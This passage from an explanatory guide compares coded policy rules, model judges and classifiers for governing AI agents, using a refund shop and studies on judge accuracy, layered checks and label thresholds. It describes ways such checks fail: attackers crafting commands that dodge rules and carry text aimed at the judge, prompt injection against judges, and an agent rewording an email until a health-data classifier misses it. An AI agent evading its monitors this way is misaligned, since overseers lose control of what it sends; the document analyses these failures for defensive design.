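A company can also run its own judge. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two models that anyone can download. Given a policy and some content, they reason about the policy to classify the content, so a developer can change the policy by editing its text. A traditional classifier learns from thousands of examples labelled by people, not from the policy itself, so a policy change requires new labels and more training. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) published ready-made safety policies as prompts for the model.

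OpenAI recommends the approach where policies have to change quickly, where the subject is too nuanced for a small classifier, or where labelled examples are scarce. But it reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate. To save computing power, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to choose what its internal version of the tool should examine. In some launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing power.

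On OpenAI's hardest test, a model scores only if it classifies an item correctly under every one of several policies. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives scores of 46.3% for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard, 52.2% for the internal tool and 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning. In June 2026, Zhang, He and colleagues ran a similar but broader test in *SafePyramid*, with 1,000 conversations and three policies for each. The model has to name exactly the rules that a chatbot broke, usually five to seven. The first policy has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The third restates that kind of policy in invented terms so that the model can't rely on what it already knows.

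| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terminology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These scores understate how well the models would do as a refund gate, which needs one verdict on one call. If GPT-5.5's errors were independent, 54% on 16 rules would mean that it judged about 96% of individual rules correctly. The same accuracy per rule would produce roughly 35% on 29 rules, so much of the drop between the first two columns may come from the length of the policy. Stronger models have come out since June.

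The kinds of error are more worrying for the shop. On the second set of policies, exceptions caused the largest share of errors for most models. A common mistake was to rely on a phrase that resembled an exception's condition and miss the context that ruled the exception out. The shop's goodwill clause is an exception, so a model could wrongly apply it just because a customer wrote the word "unfair".

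gpt-oss-safeguard recovered on the second set because it judged one rule at a time, with the relevant context already sorted. But splitting up a policy doesn't always help. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested it on DynaBench, a set of dialogues that each come with about 14 written rules. Gemma 4 26B, a mid-sized Google model, had an F1 score of 0.922 with the rules as written and 0.807 after another model had split them into yes-or-no questions. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed violations and false alarms. This result gives some support for letting a capable model read the original text.

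To save time, their own verifier processes the conversation once, then answers each question separately with "yes", "no" or "not applicable". It can check 1,000 questions against a conversation of about 4,000 tokens in under two seconds. It scored 0.885 on DynaBench, and 0.946 when it sent the larger Gemma model the three rules most likely to have been broken. Other small judges do about as well. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a four-billion-parameter model that scores 88.2 out of 100 on policies supplied at run time, against 88.8 for Gemma 4 26B.

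Results on real calls were worse. Pitis and colleagues tested their verifiers on 50 recorded calls about insurance benefits, and even the best one approved about 20% of the violations. It usually did so with high confidence, so sending only the uncertain cases to a person would catch few of these mistakes. The researchers recommend such verifiers for monitoring and for choosing what a person should review, but advise against relying on them alone for enforcement.

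A company also can't safely assume that a judge will make the same kind of error on the company's policy as on a benchmark. A second *AdaGuard* (2026), which describes an unrelated model for user-defined policies, reports results for GPT-5.2. On one set of conversations, GPT-5.2 missed only 6% of the unsafe ones, but 31% of those it flagged were safe. On DynaBench, it missed 25% of the unsafe ones, and 11% of its flags were wrong.

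Verdicts can also change for reasons unrelated to the case. In *LPG* (2026), researchers shuffled the order of the rules in a policy. Qwen3-4B, a small model, kept the same verdict on 80% of samples, or 89% if it reasoned first. With reasoning, its average accuracy stayed at about 77%, so a company that looked only at the average wouldn't have known that one verdict in nine depended on the order of the rules. A larger judge would probably be steadier, like the main one in Im's study, but coded rules don't have this problem.

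The reasons a model gives for its verdicts help with debugging, since an owner can often see which sentence the model misread. They are less reliable as a record of why it decided as it did. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include language that doesn't reflect the policy it was given. OpenAI also tested whether a user's message could make the model say "access granted" against its instructions. The larger version resisted in 73% of cases and the smaller one in 51%, both worse than the models they were built from. The test used the models as chatbots, which isn't their intended use, so it is only weak evidence of how well they would resist as judges.

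### Reasoning about rules before acting

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) argue for this kind of reasoning in *Think Before You Act*. They build on research on organizations, which finds that people follow rules more reliably when they have absorbed the reasons for them than when they only fear getting caught. They argue that a language model can read rules in the form organizations already use, consider what each rule is for, and apply it to a situation its author did not foresee. They add that the model can write down its reasoning for a later audit.

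In one design, the agent stops before each consequential action and retrieves the rules that apply. Some rules cover every agent in the company, and others cover one workflow, one agent or a temporary situation such as a supplier's failure. Where possible, each rule includes the reason for it. The agent then reasons about the action in writing and proceeds, corrects itself or passes the decision to a person.

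A test of this approach used agents that order stock for supermarkets, with four scenarios and ten differently worded runs of each. The agents decided correctly in 38 of 40 runs, and the reasoning added an average of 0.65 seconds per action. One of the two errors came in a scenario with a $45,000 order and a rule that a person must approve anything above $10,000, which a line of code would have enforced in all ten runs.

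Forty runs are too few to show much about reliability, and the study doesn't really test the argument from purpose. Bandara and colleagues say that in one scenario the agent applied a rule to an unforeseen case, when it refused to contact a supplier missing from the company's verified list. But the rule already limited contact to suppliers on that list, so a lookup would have given the same answer. They also claim that reasoning inside the agent works better than a check from outside, but they didn't compare the two.

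In Bandara and colleagues' design, the model that proposes an action also judges it, so any planted text that has misled the agent is still present when it consults the rules. They acknowledge the danger of prompt injection and recommend a deterministic layer wherever an application can't tolerate varying verdicts. They also concede that a model reads the rules afresh each time instead of absorbing them as an employee does, which weakens the comparison with people. Their argument that models can reason about a rule's purpose doesn't depend on that comparison, and it applies equally well to a separate model used as the judge.

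### Two goodwill refunds

A model judge should be most useful for clause (d), the goodwill clause. Suppose two customers each ask for a $120 refund on a coffee grinder 97 days after delivery.

Ana's grinder broke in the third week. She reported it, and the shop twice promised a replacement part that it never sent. Ben's grinder works, but he says the shop treated him unfairly because it cut the price a month after he bought his.

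The coded 90-day rule blocks both refunds. A judge with the policy and the shop's contact log has good grounds to allow Ana's, because she is late only because she waited for the shop. It should deny Ben's unless the shop had promised to match prices, since a later sale isn't unfair treatment on any ordinary reading. A competent clerk would reach the same decisions, and a strong current model probably would too. An engineer could add a rule for broken promises about spare parts, but it wouldn't cover the next customer with a valid but different complaint.

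The judge can do this only if it has the log. Suppose Ben hears about Ana and claims that the shop promised him a part as well. If the judge sees only the chat, it can't tell the two cases apart. Google's judge works from the conversation and the proposed call, so the agent or some trusted software would have to fetch the log and give it to the judge. The Cedar rule needed the same work for its delivery date.

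The policy leaves open whether goodwill can override the 90-day limit, so a judge could reasonably refuse Ana a refund and then grant one to the next customer like her. The owner can fix this without an engineer by adding a sentence: "A goodwill refund may be made after 90 days, but the $200 limit still applies."

Other cases will stay hard however clearly the owner writes the policy. If the shop answered a customer's complaint two weeks late and then apologized, two clerks might disagree about whether that was unfair. Google's judge has to answer ALLOW or DENY, while the design by Bandara and colleagues would let the judge ask a person. The shop could also run the judge several times with the clauses in a different order and send the case to a clerk if the verdicts differ. This check would miss errors that the judge makes in every run, but at $120 a refund the shop can probably afford some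 of them.

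## The case for layering both

Deciding on Ana's late refund takes judgment, while enforcing the $200 limit takes only a comparison and a record of approvals. A company can therefore enforce clauses like the limit in code and leave the rest of the policy to a model. The two kinds of check should also make different mistakes, so one may catch a bad refund that the other misses.

If either check can block a call, adding a second one reduces missed violations but increases false blocks. A violation gets through only when both checks miss it, while a permitted refund fails if either one blocks it. The size of each effect depends on which check can overrule the other and on when the software refers a call to a person.

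### Which check has the last word

Suppose the shop requires both its Cedar rules and a judge to allow each refund. Ana still doesn't get her money, because the 90-day rule denies it and the judge can't reverse a `forbid`. If the shop wants the goodwill clause to work, the coded check has to send late refunds to the judge instead of denying them. Cedar can return only allow or deny, so the software around it would have to send them. The $200 limit can stay a flat denial, because the policy specifies the only condition that lifts it.

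Under that arrangement, five requests would go like this:

| Request | Coded rules | Model judge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400, no approval on record | Deny | Doesn't run | Refused |
| $150 on day 30, customer confirmed | No objection | Allow | Paid |
| $150 to a card on day 30, customer agreed only to store credit | No objection | Deny | Refused |
| Ana's $120 on day 97 | Late, send to judge | Allow | Paid |
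| Ben's $120 on day 97 | Late, send to judge | Deny | Refused |

Running the rules first saves the shop from paying for a judge call on the $400 request. The outcome is the same, because the judge can't overturn a denial by the rules. The coded limit also restricts how much the judge can refund by mistake. If Ben convinces the judge that a spare part was promised, he gets $120, but any refund above $200 would still need a manager's approval on record.

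A clerk could decide the last two requests instead. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) gives four tests for whether software should enforce a rule while the agent is running. The software must be able to observe the event beforehand, the rule must be definite enough, the business must be able to tolerate the interruption, and reviewing the event afterward must be too late to help. By default, the paper assigns ambiguous or high-impact decisions to a person. The goodwill clause is not definite enough, and a shop with only a few such requests a week might find a clerk cheaper than building and testing a judge.

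### How companies have arranged the layers

*CrabTrap* (Franceschi, 2026) describes a proxy that Brex, a seller of corporate cards and spending software, puts between its own agents and the services they call. Coded rules first check the web address and type of each request. If any rule matches, the request is allowed or denied on that basis, with deny rules overriding allow rules. Only requests that match no rule go to a model judge, which allows or denies them under a written policy for that agent. In one production use, the judge ran on fewer than 3% of requests, because engineers write rules for frequent patterns once they have observed them.

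In this design the order does affect outcomes, because the judge never runs on a request that an allow rule matches. CrabTrap's coded rules also don't check the contents of a request. If the refund shop wrote a rule allowing calls to its refund address, an unapproved $400 refund would go through unchecked. So the shop would have to leave that address to the judge, which would then also have to compare dollar amounts.

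At Brex, a model reads a few days of an agent's requests and drafts a written policy that fits them. Engineers can replay old requests against a draft to see which verdicts would change. Franceschi reports that these drafts matched human judgment on the vast majority of new requests. But a policy made this way describes what the agent has been doing, which may not be what the company wants. Brex found so many useless requests in the logs that it removed some of its agents' tools. As of April 2026, Brex was still only planning a way for agents to request extra permissions.

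*clawpatrol* (2026), from the developer-tools company Deno, describes a firewall whose coded rules can either settle a request or send it to a person or a model. One rule from Deno's own configuration denies all access to stored secrets, and a customer can write another that holds a deletion until a person approves it. Deno also gives an example of a rule that sends any attempt to run a command inside a live container to a model judge. That rule is the closest to what the shop needs for late refunds.

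Ramp, a competitor of Brex, applies the model first. For each expense, the model reads the customer's written policy, the receipt and the card details, and recommends approval, rejection or human review. Coded conditions, described in Ramp's *Use Policy Agent for approvals*, then determine whether an approval can take effect without human review, for example only if the expense is below $1,000. Other expenses follow the customer's usual review process, and reviewers can overrule the model. At Ramp itself, the model fully handles more than 65% of approvals, according to Ramp's *How To Build Agents Users Can Trust*.

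Ramp advises customers to move most of their policy logic into the written document and keep only a few coded flags, such as one for duplicate receipts. Brex does nearly the opposite by turning common requests into rules. They probably differ because mistakes are easier to undo in Ramp's case. A reviewer at one of Ramp's customers can reverse a wrong approval and ask the employee for repayment, whereas a request that passes Brex's proxy takes effect at once.

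Code can also inform the judge's decision without making it. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026), hard rules block an action or send it to a person, while soft rules produce a risk signal that a model can weigh with the rest of the context. The shop could treat lateness this way. Code would calculate that Ana's refund is seven days late and pass that fact to the judge, which would only have to decide whether it matters.

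### AWS's custom checks beside Cedar

AWS's gateway runs the interceptor, the function that looks up records, before Cedar. Either can stop a call, and the other can't override that decision. If both allow the call, the tool runs, and another interceptor can edit its reply before the agent receives it. AWS recommends interceptors for anything that needs outside data or has to change the request, and Cedar for anything that administrators can write as a logical rule over the result.

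In AWS's insurance example, the first interceptor also exchanges the user's login token for temporary credentials that carry only that user group's permissions. The database then applies its own row and column limits. When the agent asks for every claim on file, a policyholder gets only their own, even if the Cedar rules contain a mistake.

None of the checks in the example uses a model, but an interceptor could call one. Running a judge before Cedar would be wasteful because it would also check refunds that Cedar would reject, such as the unapproved $400 one. Google recommends running the judge after the access rules, which avoids this. AWS has also added some model-based checking to the Cedar step itself. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced that policies can use results from AWS's filters for prompt injection and sensitive data.

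### Adding a judge above the rules

The best measurements of layered checks come from Chenglin Yang, who built a system for screening the commands that agents run, such as those that delete files or copy a database. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes the first version, whose coded rules look for dangerous patterns in the text of a command. Yang added a language-model judge that reviewed every action the rules hadn't blocked, and the system applied the stricter verdict. Missed dangerous actions fell from 6.4% to 0.3%, but false alarms rose from 2.1% to 4.8% and overall accuracy fell from 95.4% to 90.5%. The judge flagged routine work, such as copying files to a test server, because it had no information about the project's policies or which systems were live.

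Yang (2026) gave the judge less power in *AgentTrust*, a follow-up with the same main title. The judge could only make a verdict stricter, and only when its self-reported confidence was above a threshold. Yang first tested the rules and the judges separately, on 630 actions of the kind the rules cover and 189 less familiar ones involving cloud accounts, databases and software packages. A warning on a dangerous action counts as a miss because the action still runs.

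| Check | Familiar actions: missed | Familiar actions: false alarms | Unfamiliar actions: missed | Unfamiliar actions: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 6.1% | 2.1% | 52.9% | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 7.8% | 1.1% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 9.9% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 1.7% | 19.7% | 1.1% | 6.9% |

With Sonnet 4.6 layered above the rules, misses on the familiar actions fell to 0.9% and false alarms stayed at 2.1%. These results are good, but Yang set the thresholds by hand and reports the best setting for each set of actions.

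On the unfamiliar actions, the same arrangement gave the right verdict about 78% of the time, compared with about 85% for a strong judge alone. The judge could add objections but couldn't withdraw the rules' false alarms. Yang concludes that the judge should lead when actions are unlike those the rules cover. A company would then need some way to recognize such actions as they arrive. It would also have to exempt its firm limits from the judge's control, or the judge could approve a $400 refund that the rules deny.

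The rules did worst where harmful and harmless commands look alike. For example, a command that uploads data might be sending usage statistics or stealing passwords. Yang wrote extra rules for cloud systems, using practice examples of the same kinds of threat. These raised accuracy on cloud credentials from 40% to 70%, but accuracy on database actions stayed at 29%, compared with 86% for Opus 4.8. Opus did worst, at 78%, on monitoring, where harmless commands can closely resemble attacks. Each category has only a couple of dozen actions, so the percentages are rough.

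The tests show this limit only for rules that match text, though Yang calls it a structural limit on rules. A rule that checked an upload's destination against the company's own list would distinguish the two commands in some pairs. In other pairs, the commands are identical, as when an engineer and a thief each read the same stored password. A judge that receives only the command can't tell those apart either, and would need to know what task the agent was working on.

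Ramp's engineers distrust the confidence scores that Yang's threshold relies on. They report that a model will readily give a confidence of 70 to 80%, and nearly the same number every time, so they make it choose between approving, rejecting and asking for review. Yang's threshold could still work if higher scores go with fewer mistakes, even if a score of 80% doesn't mean the model is right 80% of the time. A company can test this on cases it has already decided. The scores may well fail that test, since the verifiers that Pitis and colleagues tried on insurance calls usually had high confidence when they approved a violation.

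### Do the layers' errors multiply?

If two checks fail independently, the chance that both miss a violation is the product of their separate miss rates. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested this in October 2026 on the three sets of actions from the AgentTrust work, which contain 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of them dangerous enough to block. One check was a layer of 174 coded rules. The others were four language-model judges, GPT-5.5 and three Claude models.

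The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 1.4% of those actions (0.134 × 0.105). The actual overlap was 7 actions, or 1.3%. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, independent errors would give an overlap of 1.1%, but their overlap was 29 actions, or 5.2%.

Yang turns such results into an effective number of layers:

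$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}$$

Here $P_{\text{joint}}$ is the share of dangerous actions that every layer misses, and $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates, which for two layers is $\sqrt{p_1 p_2}$. If two layers fail independently, $P_{\text{joint}} = g^2$ and $n$ is 2. If they have the same miss rate and always miss the same actions, $P_{\text{joint}} = g$ and $n$ is 1.

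For the rules and the judge, $g = \sqrt{0.134 \times 0.105} \approx 0.119$, so

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.0125}{\ln 0.119} \approx \frac{-4.38}{-2.13} \approx 2.1$$

For the two judges, $g$ is 0.105, so

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.0518}{\ln 0.105} \approx \frac{-2.96}{-2.25} \approx 1.3$$

Other pairs gave similar results. The rules paired with any one judge counted as 1.8 to 2.1 layers, and any two of the four judges counted as 1.2 to 1.6. A DeepSeek model paired with each of the four counted as 1.3 to 1.4, so choosing a judge from another company made little difference. But 7 shared misses is a small number, and the 95% confidence interval for the 2.1 figure runs from 1.7 to 2.5. Yang detected no correlation between the rules' errors and the judges' errors, but did not establish that they were independent.

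A check's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it added to the other checks. The extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. Yang's follow-up system also has the judge write new rules from its own verdicts, which in a simulation reduced the share of actions needing a judge from 50% to 44%. That saves money, but these rules will probably repeat the judge's mistakes, and the two layers would then fail on the same actions more often.

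How much the rules add also depends on whether flagging an action for human review counts as stopping it. If it doesn't, the three Claude judges together let through 32 of the 560 dangerous actions. Adding GPT-5.5 stops 13 of those, while adding the rules stops 28. If flagging counts, the three judges let through 26, of which GPT-5.5 stops 21 and the rules stop 22, so the advantage of the rules nearly disappears. GPT-5.5 flagged 47 dangerous actions for review, so its own miss rate is 9.8% under the first scoring and 1.4% under the second. Five of the study's conclusions changed with the scoring. A shop comparing judges should therefore first decide whether a clerk will be available to review flagged actions.

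Nobody in the study was trying to beat the checks. An attacker who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them and include text aimed at the judge, so that both checks fail together. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 46 of the 87 dangerous actions in the unfamiliar set. Even if its errors were independent of the judge's, a layer like that would let through about half of what the judge misses. Yang also ran the checks on 558 risky scripts from another research team. The rules missed 431 of them and the judges missed between 336 and 407, and this time the rules' errors partly coincided with the judges'.

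The refund shop's rules would check records instead of matching text, and Yang didn't test rules of that kind. They might do better on familiar requests, but a wrong delivery date from the interceptor could cause both the rules and the judge to get the same refund wrong. Catching labelled actions also doesn't necessarily improve an agent's work. Im measured gates on τ²-bench and found no significant effect.

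### A judge that changed without notice

Yang sent the actions to the Claude judges in batches, through a coding assistant, and recorded which model answered each call. One judge was supposed to be Claude Opus 5, but the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of its 112 batches. Twelve of these switches followed a refusal, but 36 were visible only in the field that names the model.

The switches affected 79% of the dangerous actions in the unfamiliar set, but only 32% of those in the set Yang had used to tune the rules. Yang had planned to analyze only the batches from the more common version, but didn't because that would have discarded half of the dangerous actions. Without the log, anyone comparing the judge's results across the sets would have been partly comparing two models.

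Changing the judge's model version can greatly affect its decisions. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions and raised 4 false alarms on 379 harmless ones. In a separate run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 and raised 76 false alarms. Some of that gap comes from the set-up, since an earlier run recorded as Sonnet 4.6 had 38 misses and 6 false alarms. Still, a shop whose judge changed this way could go from refusing good refunds to paying bad ones without anyone editing the policy, while its coded rules would stay the same. To guard against changes in the judge, the shop can request a fixed version, log the model that answers each call, and rerun a set of already decided refunds whenever that model changes.

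## Using model classifiers to supply facts to a policy engine

If a language model decides on refunds itself, changing the model can change who gets one. A company can instead have the model answer one narrow question, such as "does this message contain health data?" Software stores the answer as an attribute, and a coded rule decides what happens next.

Using a model classifier to supply facts to a policy engine lets the engine enforce clauses it otherwise couldn't. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a translation of a clinical agent's policy into Cedar. The translation has no rules for four of the policy's eight sections, because enforcing them would require a classifier that reads the agent's text.

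### A rule that reads a label

Suppose the refund shop forbids sending customers' health data outside the company, and its agents can send email. The shop puts an interceptor before Cedar. The interceptor checks the recipient's address, runs a classifier on the text, and overwrites two of the tool's arguments with the results.

```
// Signed-in staff may send email
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
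  action == AgentCore::Action::"MailTool___send_email",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
);

// No health data to outside addresses
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"MailTool___send_email",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when { context.input.recipientIsExternal }
unless {
  context.input has healthData &&
  context.input.healthData == "no"
};
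```

An agent now writes to a courier: "Please leave the parcel with a neighbour, as the customer is recovering from hip surgery."

1. The agent proposes a call to the email tool, with the courier's address and the text.
2. The interceptor finds that the address belongs to another company and sets `recipientIsExternal` to true.
3. It sends the text, and nothing else, to the classifier, which answers "yes". The interceptor writes this into `healthData` and logs it.
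4. The `permit` applies. The `forbid` applies too, because the recipient is external and the label isn't "no", so Cedar denies the call.
5. The agent tries again without mentioning the surgery. The classifier answers "no", and the email goes out.

Step 5 went well because the agent removed the health data. An agent could instead keep rewording the sentence until the classifier missed it. If each version had an independent 5% chance of getting through, at least one of ten versions would get through about 40% of the time. The shop should probably send the email to a person after two or three refusals.

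### Sondera's hooks and similar systems

In March 2026, Matt Maisel, a cofounder of the security company Sondera, gave a talk about controlling coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's machine. The written version, *Hooking Coding Agents with the Cedar Policy Language*, describes a system in which small programs called hooks intercept the agent's prompts, commands, file operations and web requests. A local service then adds attributes to each event, some from signatures (fixed text patterns like those virus scanners use) and others from models. Cedar uses these attributes to allow or block the event.

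One of the models labels data as public, internal, confidential or highly confidential. In a demonstration with Google's Gemini coding agent, the agent read highly confidential data, and a rule then stopped it from fetching web pages. The rule works because the service attaches the label to the whole session, so Cedar's decisions can depend on what the agent read earlier. But Sondera's example rules start by permitting everything, and this one blocks web requests only for the highest label. If the model labels a trade secret as confidential, the rule won't stop the agent from sending it out.

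Maisel argues that a coded rule differs from a model judge mainly in that people can read and change the rule, while a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can inspect. People can still read and change a rule that uses a classifier's label, but the model that produces the label is just as hard to inspect as a model judge.

*Data Flow Control* (2026) applies the idea to databases. In one example, an expense rule uses a model to answer "Is this a meal (Y/N)" because employees describe their receipts inconsistently. In another, a model periodically scans a database and lists the columns that hold protected information, including ones with unclear names such as `zip_cluster`. Rules then read the stored list. The model can still misclassify a column, but its answer stays the same until the next update, and a person can correct it.

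### What becomes deterministic

The Cedar rule always returns the same decision for the same label and other facts, but the classifier may return different labels for the same input. Sondera (2026) describes the signatures and Cedar in its software as deterministic and the optional model classifiers as probabilistic.

AWS's filters give each text a score from 0 to 1, which a Cedar rule compares with a threshold. In *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, Jinno (2026) sent the same violent message in Japanese four times, and the rule blocked it three times. Jinno thinks the score was moving above and below the threshold of 0.2. If so, Cedar made the comparison correctly all four times.

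In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) tested how much the quality of the facts matters compared with the method of applying the policy. They collected evidence in four stages about 16 tools that an agent might install, eight harmless and eight with hidden malicious code. They then gave the resulting facts, such as "this tool has network access", to three versions of one security policy, each of which decided whether to reject the tool. One version used logic rules, another was a program that added up risk scores, and the third was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with the policy in its prompt.

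| Evidence available | Logic rules: correct out of 16 | Risk scores: correct out of 16 | Language model: correct out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's description | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Plus its calls to the operating system | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| Plus its observed effects in a trial run | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Plus analysis of its source code | 13 | 11 | 13 |

With only the descriptions, the model rejected nothing, while the logic rules rejected five malicious tools and five harmless ones. Adding source code made the results worse because it showed that some harmless tools could do dangerous things. One administrative tool could run commands and capture the screen.

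Ravindran and Deochake also tested 20 scenarios in which an agent was already using its tools. In one type, the agent reads database records and then updates a project on GitHub, an outside service. The policy allows either step alone but not the two in sequence. All three versions decided every scenario correctly, but the result is less impressive because the researchers designed the scenarios together with the rules. When they removed the explicit rules from the model's prompt but kept the facts, the model decided 15 scenarios correctly and wrongly blocked four permitted ones.

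With good facts and explicit rules, code and a model did about equally well, though the model used around 3,300 tokens per scenario. This supports putting effort into getting the facts right. But the facts came from descriptions, trial runs and code analysis, not from a classifier, so the study doesn't measure how well rules work with unreliable labels.

### When most blocks are wrong

Suppose the shop's agents send 10,000 messages a month, and 100 of them are confidential because they contain health data. A classifier catches 95% of the confidential messages and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. If a rule blocks every flagged message, it makes 95 correct blocks and 198 wrong ones, since 2% of 9,900 is 198. Only about a third of the blocks are right:

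$$\frac{95}{95 + 198} \approx 0.32$$

The share of blocks that are right depends heavily on how common confidential messages are. It would be about 5% if only 10 in 10,000 messages were confidential, and 98% if half were. Test sets often contain a much higher share of violations than ordinary traffic does. In Yang's tests of judges, for example, half of the actions were dangerous. A company that picks a classifier based on such a test set may be surprised by how many ordinary messages the classifier blocks.

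Wrongly blocking an email does little harm if the agent can quickly reword it, but it does more if the customer needs the message and no rewording gets through.

### Thresholds, unknown values and second attributes

If the classifier returns a confidence score, the rule can treat high and low scores differently. Suppose 100 of the 293 flagged messages score above 0.9, and 80 of those are confidential. If the rule denied these 100 automatically, four in five denials would be right. The rule could send the other 193 to a clerk, who would find 15 more confidential messages. At a minute per message, the clerk would need a little over three hours a month.

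Cedar itself can't send a request to a clerk for approval. Lucid's *Policy as Code (Cedar)* documents a commercial gateway that handles this with a tag on each `forbid` rule. When the rule applies, the gateway reads the tag and blocks the request, allows it with a warning, or holds it for a person's approval. It's best to write the threshold in the Cedar rule, for example as `context.input.healthScore.greaterThan(decimal("0.9"))`, rather than in the classifier's software. Reviewers can then see the threshold, and changing it leaves a record.

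A second attribute can also help by reducing the number of blocks. The shop's rule already has one, because it applies only to outside recipients. If a tenth of all messages go outside the company, the number of blocks falls from 293 to about 29. The share of blocks that are correct stays at a third, unless outside messages are more or less likely than others to be confidential.

The second attribute raises that share only if it is more common among real violations than among false alarms. Cloudflare, which runs firewalls for websites, describes a rule that blocks a prompt only if it looks like an injection attempt and seems to come from an automated source. The shop could check whether the agent had opened a medical return form earlier in the session. Suppose it had done so before 90% of the confidential messages and 10% of the others. If the classifier's errors are unrelated to this, requiring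 both conditions leaves about 86 correct blocks and 20 wrong ones, but the number of confidential messages that get out rises from 5 to about 14.

A model may be unnecessary when the data has a fixed format. Cloudflare suggests using exact text patterns to detect a company's own identifiers and a model to detect personal data in ordinary prose.

The rule must also handle cases where the classifier returns "unknown" or doesn't respond. Cedar ignores a `forbid` rule that reads a missing field, so a carelessly written one would let every message out whenever the classifier was down. The shop's rule denies an external email unless the label is present and set to "no".

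Vendors handle such failures differently. Endor Labs, which checks coding agents' commands, gives its model judge up to eight seconds to decide. If the judge fails or runs out of time, a command goes through if it matched only policies that rely on the judge. Speakeasy's *Guardrails* lets the administrator choose whether to let the message through or treat the failure as a match.

AWS's gateway denies a request when it can't evaluate a filter. Jinno wrote one rule to cover two model services, and the gateway couldn't evaluate the filter for one of them, so it blocked every request to that service, including harmless ones. Denying is probably right for health data but probably not for a check on whether an email is polite enough.

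### What an auditor can check

An auditor can read the rule and see what each label leads to. The labels are separate records, so the auditor can also take a sample, have people answer the same question, and count the disagreements. Checking labels is easier than reviewing a language-model judge's verdicts, because "does this message contain health data?" has a clearer answer than "does this action comply with our policy?"

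The shop can see how a new threshold would affect real traffic before enforcing it, provided the software records enough data. According to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, the gateway can log a filter's scores along with the threshold, and count the requests for which a trial rule would have changed the decision.

Random sampling works well for finding wrong blocks but poorly for finding misses. In the example, 5 of the 9,707 unflagged messages are confidential, so an auditor who read 200 of them at random would have only about a 10% chance of finding even one. Sampling messages that scored just below the threshold works better, as does sending the classifier test messages whose correct labels are known.

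AWS recommends sampling high, low and middle scores when a company has no labelled data.

Before switching to a new classifier, the shop can also run last month's messages through it and compare its labels with the old one's. This requires keeping the messages, so the shop stores more of the health data it wants to protect.

### Where the label can still go wrong

A new version of the model can change the labels even if the rule stays the same. If it wrongly flagged 4% of ordinary messages instead of 2%, wrong blocks would double to 396, and fewer than one in five blocks would be correct. The precautions against a changed judge also work here.

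People can also write text to mislead the classifier. A narrow question helps somewhat, because the model sees less untrusted text and has less to decide. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a Google system in which a model writes a coded policy for each task a user gives an agent. If the user asks the agent to email Alice a summary of a file, code requires the agent to read that file first and allows one email, to Alice's address only. A model then answers yes or no to whether the email faithfully summarizes the file. If planted text fools that model, the agent can send Alice a bad summary, but it can't email anyone else.

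To measure security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and that every such model check returned yes. The policies still ruled out 93 to 95% of the attacks on AgentDojo, a set of short office and banking tasks. On longer tasks, where the researchers designed attacks around tools the user needed, the policies ruled out 65% with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A company can also ask what its own rules would let an agent do if the classifier always gave the answer an attacker wanted. Under the shop's email rule, the agent could send health data outside the company. If the shop used a classifier to decide whether a manager had approved a refund, the agent could issue refunds above the $200 limit.

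A model classifier can still make ordinary mistakes when it is asked a narrow question. In one of Tiffany and colleagues' tests, a user asked the agent to update a "standing order" for rent. The model check rejected the change because the bank's records listed the rent as a one-time payment.

With some labels, the classifier also makes the decision that the rule appears to make. For clause (d), the goodwill clause, an engineer could add an attribute called `treatedUnfairly` and permit a late refund whenever it is true. The rule would be short and easy to audit, but the classifier would decide what counts as unfair. Even Sondera's label "Confidential", which its guide defines as "sensitive business information", leaves the model to judge what is sensitive.

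The shop could instead ask questions that are more factual. In Ana's case, it might ask whether the contact log contains a promise of a replacement part and whether a later entry shows that the shop sent it. The person writing the rule would decide that a broken promise counts as unfair treatment. An auditor could check each answer against the log. Other complaints would still go to a clerk or a judge.

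## How much of a policy can be written as code

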